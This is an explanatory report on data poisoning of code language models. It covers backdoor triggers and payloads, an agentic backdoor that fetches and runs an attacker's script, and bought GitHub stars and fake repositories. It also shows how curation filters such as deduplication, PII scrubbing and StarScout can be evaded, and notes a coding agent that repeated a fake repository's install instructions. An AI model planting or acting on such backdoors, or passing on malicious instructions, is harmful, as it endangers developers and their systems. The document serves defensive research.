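# Filtering, provenance and auditing of code training data against poisoning

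## How public code becomes training data and how it can be poisoned

Data poisoning means putting chosen material into a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Models that write software are easy to target because their developers gather source code from public repositories (project folders on hosting sites such as GitHub), which anyone with a free account can create. To keep planted code out, developers can filter the files or check their provenance, a verifiable record of where a file came from, who published it and whether it has changed. They can also audit the training data and the finished model for signs of tampering.

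A code model is a language model trained on source code. It breaks text into tokens, each about the size of a short word or a symbol, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model can finish a line or write a whole function by producing one token after another. If another program runs its output as commands, the model can also work as an agent that edits files and operates a computer. Because training rewards matching the corpus, faults included, the model tends to repeat a mistake that most programs in the corpus make at the same point, and poisoning exploits this tendency.

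Learning this way takes more code than any company could commission. *Seed-Coder* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) calls GitHub the most abundant and valuable source for training such models and uses it as the main component of its own corpus. The paper also notes that the makers of the leading closed models had disclosed very little about their data, so outsiders know about the process mostly from developers who publish their methods.

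### From repository to model

The best-documented recent example is *The Stack v3*, an open collection of source code published in 2026 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Its crawler, a program that downloads files automatically, got its list of repositories from a public log of GitHub activity and the catalogue of Software Heritage, an archive of source code. It took one snapshot of the latest version of each repository's main branch, and finished in August 2025 with 224 million repositories. A file that was public when the snapshot was taken entered the raw corpus even if its owner deleted it the next day.

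Developers use different criteria to choose repositories. Hugging Face required five stars (public bookmarks from other users) for forks, which are copies of someone else's repository, and set no minimum for the rest. Its sample rows include a navigation-bar exercise and a music survey with no stars. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) set a minimum of 10 stars for repositories in its own crawl. For histories of code changes, *Seed-Coder* required at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 recorded changes and 100 days of maintenance. Stars, forks and account age are reputation signals, public signs of a repository's standing, and an attacker can try to fake them.

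Licence and language filters come next. Hugging Face excluded files under restrictive licences but kept permissively licensed files and files with no detectable licence. An attacker can therefore pass the licence filter by attaching a permissive licence or including no licence.

Quality rules then remove files that do not look like useful code. Hugging Face dropped files with less than 25% alphabetic characters, most files whose lines averaged more than 100 characters, and files with large blocks of encoded data. *Seed-Coder* replaced such rules with a model that grades files. The team had a large language model score 222,066 files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, trained a smaller model to reproduce the scores, and discarded roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of the files. The reusability criterion included being free of logical errors, but security was not one of the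 four criteria.

Near-duplicate removal, which groups files that are almost the same and discards some from each group, may run before or after the quality rules. For *The Stack v3*, Hugging Face grouped files with an estimated overlap of at least 70% and kept the copy from the repository with the most stars. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also ranked near-duplicates by stars for *UltraData-Code*, but kept about half of each group. A star count can therefore determine which of two nearly identical files reaches the model, even when the developer set no minimum number of stars.

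This fixed sequence is a curation pipeline, and the survival rate of a set of documents is the share that the pipeline keeps. In the *Seed-Coder* pipeline, deduplication and a syntax check alone cut the raw volume by about 98%. Tu and colleagues started from about 192 million repositories and had 3.98 billion files after general filtering. But these steps mostly remove repetition, non-code and damaged files, and an attacker can write an original, tidy file that parses correctly, so a low average survival rate is poor evidence of safety. The Hugging Face training set still draws on 173 million of the 224 million crawled repositories, about 4.9 trillion tokens in all, and its documentation includes a warning that malicious code may be present.

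The model then learns to predict text and code from the corpus during pretraining, the first and largest training stage. Post-training turns the model into an assistant or agent through fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what scored well. Developers usually control post-training data more tightly, but they can use public code again between pretraining and post-training. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) includes an intermediate stage on repositories from the pretraining corpus of Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The *daVinci-LLM* developers also combined their own crawl with an earlier Nemotron code dataset. Because developers reuse data in this way, one planted file that passes one company's filters can reach several models.

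There is also steady demand for fresh crawls, and each one gives an attacker another chance to get poisoned code into the training data. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article on *The Stack v3*, points out that a model trained on a 2023 snapshot has no information about newer frameworks and language versions.

### Triggers, payloads and aims

A harmless example shows the parts of an attack. Suppose someone publishes many small programs that greet the user. Those with the comment "Project Heron" at the top print "Good evening" at any hour, and the others print "Hello". A model trained on enough of them may write "Good evening" whenever the comment appears and behave normally otherwise. The comment is the trigger, the text or context that sets off the planted behaviour. The odd greeting is the payload, the output the attacker wants. A planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is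 present is a backdoor.

Papers define "poisoning" differently. The threat model in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) separates backdoor attacks from "poisoning attacks", which have no explicit trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for both and makes a distinction more useful to defenders, between data poisoning, where the attacker changes only the training data, and model poisoning, where the attacker interferes with the training procedure and hands over a compromised model. No filter on the training data can prevent model poisoning.

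Some data poisoning attacks aim to make a code model suggest insecure code in chosen contexts, for example wherever a programmer sets up encryption. These attacks need no artificial trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) examines a triggerless version in which the model still behaves correctly on regular inputs. The insecure code does harm only if a programmer accepts it, and code review may still catch it.

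An agent removes some of that protection, because its output can run without anyone reading it first. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor whose payload is a shell command that downloads and runs a script from an address the attacker controls. The attacker can change that script after the model is in use. One of their triggers was a file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path could appear on that company's machines without further action by the attacker.

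Other people want to make models worse in general. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against data collection in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. One of these tools, Poison Fountain, feeds crawlers text and code that reads normally but contains deliberate errors. This kind of poisoning has no trigger and no particular victim. General damage should take much more poisoned material than a backdoor, since the wrong code has to compete with correct code across the whole corpus rather than in one narrow context.

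### What the attacker can and cannot do

The standard attacker in this research can only publish files. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) describes two ways to do this. The attacker can contribute poisoned code to a popular repository, or upload a new repository and boost its visibility until model developers collect it. The developers then unknowingly train on the poisoned code. In Hu and colleagues' version, the attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or the mixture of clean data, and has no access to the training machines or the format in which the finished agent will receive its instructions.

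An attacker can see some of the pipeline behind an open dataset. Hugging Face publishes its thresholds and runs a page where developers can check whether *The Stack v3* contains their code. The page is meant for people who want their code removed, but an attacker could also use it to confirm that a planted repository got in. Closed laboratories offer no such confirmation, though an attacker can reasonably guess that their pipelines resemble the public ones.

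### The first demonstration against code completion

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, posted in 2020 and published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021) was the first paper to show that poisoning could change a code model's suggestions to other people. The researchers attacked two autocompleters, which suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. One used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that reads raw text. The other followed Pythia, a Microsoft design that reads a program's syntax tree and had shipped in a product. Both were trained on 2,800 popular Python repositories.

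The team wanted payloads, or "baits", that looked plausible in context and would cause a serious vulnerability if a programmer accepted them. The first of the three they chose was ECB, an encryption mode that leaks patterns because it gives identical blocks of data identical ciphertext. The second was SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections with a name very close to that of the safe option. The third was a low number of iterations when deriving a key from a password, which reduces the computation needed to guess the password. The trigger was the place where a programmer chooses the mode, protocol or iteration count.

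For each bait, the team inserted lines that made the insecure choice into ordinary files, using at least 800 files per attack. In the model-poisoning experiments, they fine-tuned an already trained autocompleter on these files. In the data-poisoning experiments, they added the files to the corpus and trained a model from scratch. The widely quoted result, that the model's confidence in the insecure option rose from 0–20% to 30–100% in almost all cases, comes from model poisoning. Data poisoning, which anyone with a GitHub account could attempt, was usually weaker. For attacks aimed at all users, average confidence in the bait changed as follows.

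| Autocompleter and bait | Before | After model poisoning | After data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 7.8% | 100.0% | 88.2% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 21.4% | 91.5% | 60.9% |
| GPT-2, few iterations | 8.0% | 100.0% | 24.5% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 0.0% | 87.6% | 36.9% |

Even at 24.5%, the low iteration count became the top suggestion in 77.4% of the test files because no other number scored higher. Data poisoning barely changed overall accuracy, so an ordinary quality test would not have detected it.

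Schuster and colleagues also tried to restrict the bait to one victim's repository by tying it to features of that repository's files. With model poisoning of GPT-2, ECB became the top suggestion in 73.6% of cases in the targeted repositories and 0.3% elsewhere. With data poisoning, the figures were 49.5% and 22.0%. An attacker who can only publish files may therefore affect many people besides the intended victim, which also makes the attack more likely to be discovered.

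The defences then available did badly at finding the poisoned files. Activation clustering and spectral signatures flag training examples that produce unusual patterns inside the model. Their recall, the share of poisoned files that a filter catches, ranged from 39% to 100%. Their false positive rate, the share of harmless files that a filter wrongly removes, ranged from 17.8% to 89.8%, even though the team gave the defender examples from the attacker's own poisoning set. If one file in a thousand were poisoned, a filter with the best of these results, 100% recall and 17.8% false positives, would discard about 178 harmless files for each poisoned one.

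Fine-pruning, which removes the model's least active units and then retrains it on clean data, worked better. It stopped the poisoned GPT-2 from offering ECB as its top suggestion. However, it lowered completion accuracy by about 2 percentage points for GPT-2 and about 7 for Pythia, and it requires a dataset that the developer already trusts to be clean.

The experiment was very small in scale. *The Stack v3* draws on about 60,000 times as many repositories as these autocompleters did, and the experiment could not show whether the attack's success depends on the share of planted files or on their absolute number.

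### Four conditions for a planted file

For an attack to work in practice, a developer must collect the planted files, the curation pipeline must keep them, the model must learn from them, and the effect must outlast post-training. Most experiments assume the first two conditions. Schuster and colleagues put their files directly into the training corpus, bypassing the selection by stars that the other repositories had passed. Hu and colleagues mixed theirs into FineWeb, a web corpus that had already been filtered.

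Filtering and provenance checks can act on those two conditions. If an attack needs *n* files to reach the training set, and developers collect a share *c* of what the attacker publishes and keep a share *s* of what they collect, the attacker has to publish *n*/(*c* × *s*) files. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. If developers collected everything the attacker published, a filter that caught 90% of poisoned files would raise the requirement from 250 files to 2,500, and one that caught 99% would raise it to 25,000. Generating 2,500 files is not very difficult. The calculation also assumes that the filter catches the same share when attackers try to evade it, and attackers have learned to hide payloads from static analysis, the rule-based checking of source code without running it.

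Whether the model learns the behaviour depends partly on its size. Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They defined the attack success rate as the share of test prompts containing the trigger for which the model produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts. With the file-path trigger and their stronger design, the rate for the finished agents was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. A poison share of 0.1%, or 100 million tokens here, is generous to the attacker, but the attack still had some success at much lower shares.

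The last condition offered the developer little protection in these tests. For the largest model, Hu and colleagues measured success rates of 92.0% after fine-tuning on clean examples, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A rare string of characters worked far less well as a trigger, with a success rate of 10.5% by the end of training. Success rates were low straight after pretraining, before the model had learned the conversation format that agents use, and the backdoor emerged only with fine-tuning. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily have missed it.

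## Fake repositories and bought stars on GitHub

To get planted files into a corpus, an attacker has to publish them, keep them online until a crawler arrives and satisfy the model developer's rules for selecting repositories. Most of the evidence on how hard this is comes from criminals who use GitHub to spread malware, and who wanted developers to run their files rather than to reach training sets. Their campaigns are good evidence that someone can publish at this scale, but we can infer little from them about whether the files would survive a curation pipeline.

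### Malware campaigns as a measure of scale

*Over 100,000 Infected Repos Found on GitHub* (2024), by the security company Apiiro, describes the largest of these campaigns. The operators cloned existing repositories, mostly little-known bots for social media and games, and added a program that fetches malware. They uploaded the clones under the original names, used scripts to fork each one thousands of times, and promoted them on forums and chat servers. Apiiro counted more than 100,000 infected repositories between November 2023 and the end of February 2024, and estimated that there were millions including those GitHub had already removed. Checkmarx, another security company, thought the forks were meant to make the clones look legitimate.

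GitHub automatically removed most of the forks within a few hours. Apiiro estimated that about 1% survived, which still came to thousands. Repositories the operators had uploaded by hand tended to stay up.

Removal within hours would hamper a poisoning attack more than these figures suggest. An attacker who publishes 1,000 repositories a day, each lasting six hours, has about 250 online at any moment. But a crawler like the one behind *The Stack v3* works from a list and may reach a repository weeks after it first appears in the activity log. By then a repository that lasted six hours is gone, so 100 repositories that stay up for a year would help an attacker more than 100,000 that are removed within hours.

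In June 2026, a developer who had found a copy of their own project on GitHub published *I discovered a large-scale malware distribution campaign on GitHub*, which describes a search for similar copies. Each copy was a new repository with the original's contributors and complete history of commits (recorded changes). The only addition was a link in the README, the project's front page, to an archive containing a Trojan. The operators kept deleting this last commit and publishing it again so that the repository always looked freshly updated. The developer searched several days of GitHub's public activity log for repositories with similarly timed updates and found 40,000 candidates, of which 10,000 matched the whole pattern.

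Many of the 10,000 repositories had been online for months, and some for more than a year. GitHub took about six weeks to remove the first two after the developer reported them. When the full list became public, GitHub deleted most of the repositories on it. A second run of the script found new ones, which were still online 14 days later.

Island's *AgentBaiting* (July 2026) reports about 7,600 malicious repositories in an operation called FakeGit. About 1,400 of them had an AI theme, though press accounts could give the impression that they all did, and just over 800 of those 1,400 posed as add-ons for AI agents. The method was similar: copied or invented projects, profiles that imitated real developers (one username differed from the original by a single character), and a README with a link to an archive of malware. The operation had run for years, but the AI-themed wave built up in March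 2026 and peaked in April. Some repositories from that wave were still accessible when Island collected its data. The June search probably found many of the same repositories, since both reports link theirs to the same malware, so the two counts should not be added together.

Island traced the 7,600 repositories to about 6,600 profiles, little more than one repository per profile. Paganini (2026), in *222 GitHub Repositories Linked to Fake Go Package Malware Operation*, reports that the security company Socket found a similar ratio, with 222 repositories across 190 accounts. Limiting how many repositories a developer takes from one account would therefore have removed few of them. Writing the front matter also takes less effort now. Trend Micro's *AI-Assisted Fake GitHub Repositories Fuel SmartLoader and LummaStealer Distribution* describes operators who used AI-generated text to make their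 repositories look genuine.

A poisoner could not reuse these repositories unchanged. In the two 2026 campaigns, the malware was in a compressed archive, which can't serve as source code for training, and much of the surrounding code was copied from a real project, which near-duplicate removal is designed to catch. The poisoner would need original source files with the payload in the text. The ability to run thousands of accounts and keep repositories online for months would still be useful for poisoning.

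The Megalodon attack of May 18, 2026 targeted existing repositories rather than creating fake ones. The attackers pushed 5,718 commits to 5,561 repositories in about six hours, according to SafeDep, the company that discovered the attack. SecurityWeek covers it in *Over 5,500 GitHub Repositories Infected in ‘Megalodon’ Supply Chain Attack*. The commits added or replaced workflow files, which contain commands that GitHub runs automatically to build and test a project, and the new commands stole passwords and access keys. StepSecurity explains that the attackers pushed straight to the main branch of projects that did not require a second person to review changes. In one affected project, Tiledesk, the malicious code remained for at least three days. It was still on the main branch when SafeDep published its findings, according to a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social.

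### How StarScout finds bought stars

Publishing a repository is free, but a new repository has no stars. He, Kapravelos and colleagues studied the market for stars in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (2024), which they presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026. Sellers offer stars in batches, users trade them in exchange groups, and some companies give gifts to people who star a project. The researchers built a detector called StarScout and ran it on the public record of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which contains 326 million stars.

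StarScout relies on two constraints that sellers can't easily avoid. A seller must either create throwaway accounts or reuse accounts for many customers, and must deliver each order within the promised time.

The low-activity signature is meant to catch throwaway accounts by picking out those that starred one repository, took at most one other action there on the same day, and did nothing else. Many real people also sign up, star something and lose interest, so StarScout ignores stars from matching accounts unless a repository has at least 50 of them.

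The lockstep signature is meant to catch accounts that sellers reuse. Take a group of accounts *U* and a group of repositories *R*, and fix four numbers: *n*, *m*, *ρ* and Δ*t*. The two groups are in lockstep if:

- *U* contains at least *n* accounts and *R* at least *m* repositories; and
- for every repository *r* in *R*, there is a date *t* such that at least *ρn* of the accounts in *U* starred *r* between *t* and *t* + Δ*t*.

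The dates and accounts can differ between repositories. Suppose *n* is 4, *m* is 3, *ρ* is 0.5 and Δ*t* is 30 days, so that each of three repositories needs stars from two of four accounts within 30 days. Accounts A and B star the first repository on March 3 and March 10. B and C star the second on April 5 and April 28. A and D star the third on June 1 and June 2. The group is in lockstep, although no account starred all three repositories. If D had starred the third repository in August instead, only two repositories would have met the condition, and the group would not have been in lockstep.

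He and colleagues set *n* to 50, *m* to 10, *ρ* to 0.5 and Δ*t* to 30 days. A match therefore needs at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, and every repository must have received at least 25 stars from the group within a 30-day period. Checking every combination would take far too long, so StarScout uses an algorithm that Facebook deployed against fake likes. The algorithm starts from individual repositories and enlarges the group step by step. It scales well but is not guaranteed to find every group.

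The two signatures flagged 6.0 million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories. Some of those repositories had not bought stars, because sellers' accounts also star popular projects as camouflage. The researchers kept only repositories where fake stars made up more than 10% of the total and where, in at least one month, fake stars numbered more than 50 and exceeded real ones. That left 18,617 repositories, with 3.81 million fake stars from about 301,000 accounts. People often quote the 6.0 million stars and the 18,617 repositories together, but the 6.0 million includes stars in repositories that this step removed.

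To estimate recall, the team used a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. StarScout found 688 of the campaign's 847 repositories (81%) and 11,903 of its 15,672 accounts (76%). Every repository in the campaign had more than 50 stars, so the test could not measure how well StarScout detects smaller star orders.

False positives were harder to estimate, because nobody outside the trade in stars can prove that a given star was bought. The researchers instead checked how much of what they had flagged was gone from GitHub by January 2025.

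| | Flagged by StarScout | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories deleted | 90.4% | 5.0% |
| Accounts deleted | 57.1% | 3.5% |

This is strong evidence that most flagged repositories were involved in some kind of misconduct. It is weaker evidence about start-ups that buy stars to impress investors, since GitHub has less reason to delete their repositories. Most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and the researchers infer that they were mainly used to trick people into downloading malware.

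Fake stars never made up more than about 1% of the stars given in a month, but they were concentrated in fast-rising repositories. In July 2024, 16.7% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign behind them. A developer looking for newly popular projects that month would have found a much higher share with such campaigns than one sampling GitHub at random.

### Small orders that the detector ignores

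StarScout uses the number 50 throughout because sellers usually require an order of at least 50 stars. That is sensible for measuring the market but too high for protecting training data, because developers often set much lower star thresholds, such as the 10 stars for *daVinci-LLM*. A repository that buys only 10 or 20 stars stays below both the 25 that the lockstep signature requires and the 50 that the low-activity signature requires. One seller in the researchers' price list accepted orders of 20, and people who swap stars with each other don't have to meet any minimum.

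The 18,617 repositories are therefore a lower bound on manipulation, and the study can't show how common small purchases are. Island's examples suggest that even a few stars can help deceive people. Island gives star counts for six of the fake repositories: 90, 63, 32, 19, 10 and 5. It is not known whether the operators bought these stars. Even if every star was fake, StarScout would have ignored at least four of the six repositories, but five would have met a 10-star minimum.

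### The price of passing a star filter

He et al. found seven sellers through an ordinary web search in July 2024. Prices ranged from $0.10 to $1.62 per star, and minimum orders from 20 to 100 stars. Most sellers promised delivery within hours or days. These prices can be used to calculate the cost of lifting 250 repositories over a star threshold if the attacker places a separate order for each one.

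| Minimum stars required | Cheapest order per repository | Cheapest total for 250 | Total at the highest listed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 20 stars at $0.12 | $600 | $20,250 |
| 50 | 50 stars at $0.12 | $1,500 | $20,250 |
| 100 | 100 stars at $0.10 | $2,500 | $40,500 |

Raising the threshold from 10 stars to 100 adds $1,900 to the attacker's cheapest bill. It would also remove a great many honest repositories.

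The table overstates the attacker's cost, because the 250 in the earlier calculation counted documents, and one repository can hold 250 files. Buying 100 stars for a single repository costs $10. An attacker might still spread the files across several repositories so that one deletion or one filter doesn't remove them all, but the star filter doesn't require this.

GitHub removes fake stars when it finds them, but unevenly. One phishing repository in the study lost almost all of its 149 stars, while another still had 175 of its 197 about a year later. A careful attacker would therefore buy extra stars, which adds to the cost. Some pipelines also use stars for other purposes, such as deciding which of two near-duplicates to keep, so the same purchase may affect more than one step.

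A developer could run StarScout on a crawl before counting stars. If the threshold is 50 and the detector catches 81% of the attacker's repositories, as it did in the known campaign, the attacker has to publish about 1,330 repositories to get 250 through. This raises the attacker's minimum cost from $1,500 to about $8,000 and costs the developer little. With a threshold of 10, the detector would add nothing, because the attacker never needs to place an order large enough to be detected.

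### Forks, contributors and age

Stars are the easiest signal to buy, and combining them with other signals may not keep out malicious repositories. *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Transformer Models for Code Completion* (2021) selected Java repositories with at least 100 commits, 10 contributors and 10 stars, to exclude toy and personal projects. The rule probably did that well, but it would have done little against the trojan repositories of June 2026. Those copied the commits and contributors of real projects, so the attackers would have needed to buy only the stars.

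Fork counts are no more reliable than star counts. The campaign that Apiiro reported produced thousands of forks. He et al. also found that about 7% of the accounts in fake-star campaigns starred and forked repositories in similar proportions, and they suspect that these accounts belong to merchants who sell both.

To meet a rule like *Seed-Coder*'s 100 days of maintenance, an attacker who starts today has to wait or take over an older account. Waiting isn't difficult, though. One repository in the StarScout study looked like a machine-learning project for its first six months, before someone added a link to malware. A rule about age would delay an attacker by months and also exclude the newest code.

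Issues, pull requests and discussion between users are harder to fake convincingly than stars, and accounts in fake-star campaigns rarely produced them. This activity would probably separate real projects from fakes better than stars do. But most legitimate repositories have none of it either, so a filter that required it would leave a very small corpus.

Language models do not reliably detect fake repositories. When He et al. used OpenAI's o3-mini to check their own classification of repositories, it sometimes missed phishing repositories with a plausible README. In Island's tests, the coding agent Claude Code identified one fake repository in some runs, but in another run it repeated the fake's installation instructions to the user.

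*StarCoder* (2023) describes an open code model trained on star counts as well as code. About a fifth of the training files began with a label placing the repository's star count in one of five bands, from zero to more than 1,000. The model could then learn how code with many stars differs from code with none. If a user adds a high-star label to a prompt in the hope of better code, the model has learned to imitate files with that label, including any with bought stars. Nobody has shown this to be a practical attack, but it would let bought stars influence the model's output as well as get files through the filter.

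### Why a short-lived boost can be enough

The StarScout study tested whether fake stars attract real ones. The researchers followed repositories month by month and estimated that a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, 0.03% more the month after, and about 0.04% fewer from then on. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month, about five times the figure for fake stars. The researchers are cautious about causes, since a maintainer who buys stars may also neglect the project in other ways.

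Buying stars is a poor way to build a following, but a poisoner doesn't need one. The filter compares the star count with a threshold when the developer collects the data. Bought stars count as soon as the seller delivers them, and changes to the count after collection make no difference.

The attacker does not know when the crawl will happen. A repository that GitHub deletes quickly may be gone by then, and 84% of the repositories with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days. A tidy repository without malware is more likely to last until the crawl, because GitHub has no obvious reason to remove it. If the fake stars disappeared, the attacker could buy them again. Six purchases over a year, at the lowest price for a 10-star threshold, would cost $3,600 for all 250 repositories.

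Developers could also hold a snapshot for a few months and then drop every repository that GitHub has deleted in the meantime. The deletion rates above suggest that this would eventually remove about nine in ten of the repositories that StarScout flags, along with about one in twenty ordinary ones. I expect it to work much less well against poisoned code, because GitHub deletes repositories for spreading malware or breaking its rules, and a planted file with a weak encryption setting does not obviously do either.

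### What a star filter costs the model

A developer might accept weak protection if it were free. Two experiments suggest that it isn't.

In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a series of 1.1-billion-parameter models on Python, Java and JavaScript, changing one filter at a time. One filter kept only repositories with at least five stars, because they expected popular repositories to contain better code. It cut the data by about 69%, from 268 to 83 gigabytes. More than 40% of the files had come from repositories with no stars.

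The filtered model did worse on everything the team measured. On two sets of short programming problems, the share it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in all three languages. The team also removed single lines from working programs and asked each model to restore them. The share restored exactly fell from 64% to 54% in Java, from 61% to 57% in JavaScript and from 42% to 37% in Python. None of the other three filters in the experiment reduced performance by a comparable amount.

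Ben Allal and colleagues attribute the filtered model's lower scores partly to the quality of its data. Having less data could also have lowered its scores. Both models processed 118 billion tokens, so the filtered one repeated a smaller dataset more often. But its scores fell behind early in training, before repetition should have mattered much.

*OpenCoder* (2024) repeated the test with two models of 1.5 billion parameters and the same five-star minimum. The model trained on unfiltered data again performed better, even though the one trained on filtered data was better at predicting its own training text. The developers attribute this to starred code being cleaner but more uniform, which makes it easier to predict and less useful to learn from. They also found that the filter had made the data noticeably less diverse.

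Both tests used small models, a single threshold and short, self-contained problems, so they don't show how a star filter would affect a large model that works as an agent on whole projects, where well-maintained repositories may matter more. Developers still differ on whether to filter by stars. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) calls stars and forks a valuable metric for finding high-quality code, and the *daVinci-LLM* developers set a minimum star count in 2026. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* instead keeps repositories in which at least 20% of the code files import another file from the same repository. This is a reasonable test of whether a repository is a real project, but an attacker can pass it by adding import statements.

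A strict star filter can also increase the share of planted repositories in a dataset. *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (2024) used a minimum of 50 stars for its dataset, following an earlier code model. *Multi-Lingual Development & Programming Languages Interoperability* (2024) counted 414,486 GitHub projects above that level, after excluding a few with more than 20 languages. That is about one project for every 540 of the 224 million repositories crawled for *The Stack v3*. If 250 planted repositories pass the filter, their share of the collection is about 540 times as large as it would have been without it. If a backdoor needs a certain share of the training data rather than a certain number of documents, the filter could make the attack easier for someone who buys enough stars to pass it.

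### Hijacked repositories

Everything so far assumes that the attacker has to build a reputation from nothing, but the Megalodon attackers used the reputations of other people's repositories. On the afternoon of May 18, they changed files in 5,561 repositories, about 22 times the 250 in the earlier calculation. Stars, contributors and age describe a repository's past, so they stay the same when someone with a stolen key changes a file. A star filter would have treated each of these repositories the same way that evening as it had that morning.

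They changed workflow configuration files, which some code corpora include and others leave out. The reports describe a compromised access token or deploy key, and anyone with that kind of access could have edited the source code instead.

Hijacking has disadvantages for a poisoner. It requires stolen credentials and is plainly a crime, whereas publishing bad code under one's own account may not be. Real projects also have owners who may notice a strange commit and reverse it. StepSecurity observes that workflow files get much less scrutiny than application code, so a change to the program itself might not have lasted as long. But owners cannot be relied on to notice. The attackers forged author names and made their commits look like routine automated maintenance, and the Tiledesk maintainer missed them.

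The best countermeasure is for projects to accept changes to the main branch only after a second person has reviewed them, so that a stolen key is no longer enough to alter it. Model developers can't impose that rule on other people's repositories, but they can choose which version of a repository to copy. The 2021 study of Java code used each project's latest tagged release instead of the newest state of its main branch, because released code was more likely to be syntactically correct. Only 3,175 of the 6,000 selected repositories had a release. Copying only releases would have kept out the Megalodon commits on the day of the attack. From the next day, however, the Tiledesk maintainer was publishing new package versions containing the malicious code.

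## Duplicate removal and malware scanning in The Stack v2

Files from a planted repository that reaches the crawl must still pass through the curation pipeline. The best-documented pipeline for code is the one that produced The Stack v2, the training corpus for BigCode's StarCoder2 models. BigCode is an open research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li et al., 2024) describes the pipeline step by step. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, calls The Stack v2 the current industry standard. *Common Corpus* (2025), an open collection of training text, takes its code from the first two versions of The Stack and reuses the v2 quality filters. A gap in this pipeline can therefore affect models that BigCode did not train.

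BigCode designed the steps to improve quality, respect licences and remove known malware. Any protection against poisoning is a side effect.

### Selection and rule-based filters

The team started from Software Heritage's copy of GitHub as of September 6, 2023, and took only the latest commit on each repository's main branch. This leaves out anything planted on a side branch and anything a maintainer had reversed before the archive's last visit. But if an owner cleaned up a hijacked file a week after that visit, the corpus would still contain the poisoned version. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, cites a finding that 17% of the files in The Stack v2 have a newer version in their own repository, and that about one in six of those newer versions is a bug fix.

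The pipeline next removed exact duplicate repositories. It computed a hash of each repository's contents, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and kept one repository per hash. This would reduce thousands of unmodified forks of one malicious clone, like those in the campaign that Apiiro found, to a single copy. But an attacker can evade this check by adding a blank line to one file in each repository.

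The licence rules, like those for *The Stack v3*, kept both permissively licensed and unlicensed files. GitHub's metadata gave no licence for about 97% of repositories, so the team ran a licence scanner on files with names like LICENSE or README and applied any licence it found to all files in the same folder and its subfolders. The rules would stop only an attacker who cloned a copyleft or commercially licensed project and left its licence in place.

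The quality rules, which Hugging Face later reused for *The Stack v3*, set limits on line length, alphabetic characters and encoded data. The encoded-data rule removes a file if a single encoded run exceeds 1,024 characters or if encoded text makes up more than half of the file. Other rules remove files with more than 100,000 lines and files with a phrase such as "automatically generated" in the first five lines. These rules would stop some conventional malware, because malware writers often compress a program into one very long line or hide it in a long encoded string. A weak encryption setting or a download command takes up a few dozen ordinary characters and triggers none of the rules.

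Lozhkov and colleagues report 56.93 million Python files in the deduplicated corpus and 56.19 million in the final training set for the largest model. Together, the filters applied after deduplication therefore removed only about 1.3% of the Python files, and a planted file that looked like ordinary Python would very probably have stayed in.

The number of Java files fell from 154 million to 62 million, mainly because the team cut Java to 200 gigabytes to balance the mixture. An attacker would have had to publish about 2.5 times as many Java files to get the same number into training. But this sampling removes clean files at the same rate, so the poisoned share of the corpus stays the same.

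The step that replaces personal information might break some payloads by accident. The StarPII model finds names, email addresses, keys, passwords and IP addresses in the source code, and the pipeline replaces them. If a planted shell command fetched its script from a numeric IP address, a model trained on the data would probably learn the command with the wrong address. StarPII does not look for domain names, so an attacker could use one instead.

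StarCoder2 was also trained on material other than the repositories' source files, and the checks on it varied. For pull requests (proposed changes to a project), the pipeline kept only those that someone had approved or merged. It sampled a smaller share from repositories that had many, keeping about 100 from a repository with more than 1,000. The description of the source-code pipeline includes no similar limit on how much one repository can contribute. Documentation from the websites of popular software libraries went through near-duplicate removal but no malware scan.

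### How near-duplicate removal works

Near-duplicate removal is the step most like a defence against poisoning, because it limits how often an attacker can repeat the same file. The pipeline first turns each file into a set of 5-grams, which are runs of five consecutive tokens. The code published in *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* (Mou, 2023) treats each word or number between punctuation marks or spaces as a token, so new indentation or extra brackets don't change the 5-grams. A file of 200 tokens has 196 5-grams, because the last one starts at token 196.

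The similarity of two files is the Jaccard similarity of their sets *A* and *B*:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The Jaccard similarity *J* of two files is the number of 5-grams that appear in both divided by the number that appear in at least one. If each file has 100 and they share 80, the union has 120 and *J* is about 0.67. BigCode set the threshold at 0.7, so two files can share four-fifths of their 5-grams and still count as different.

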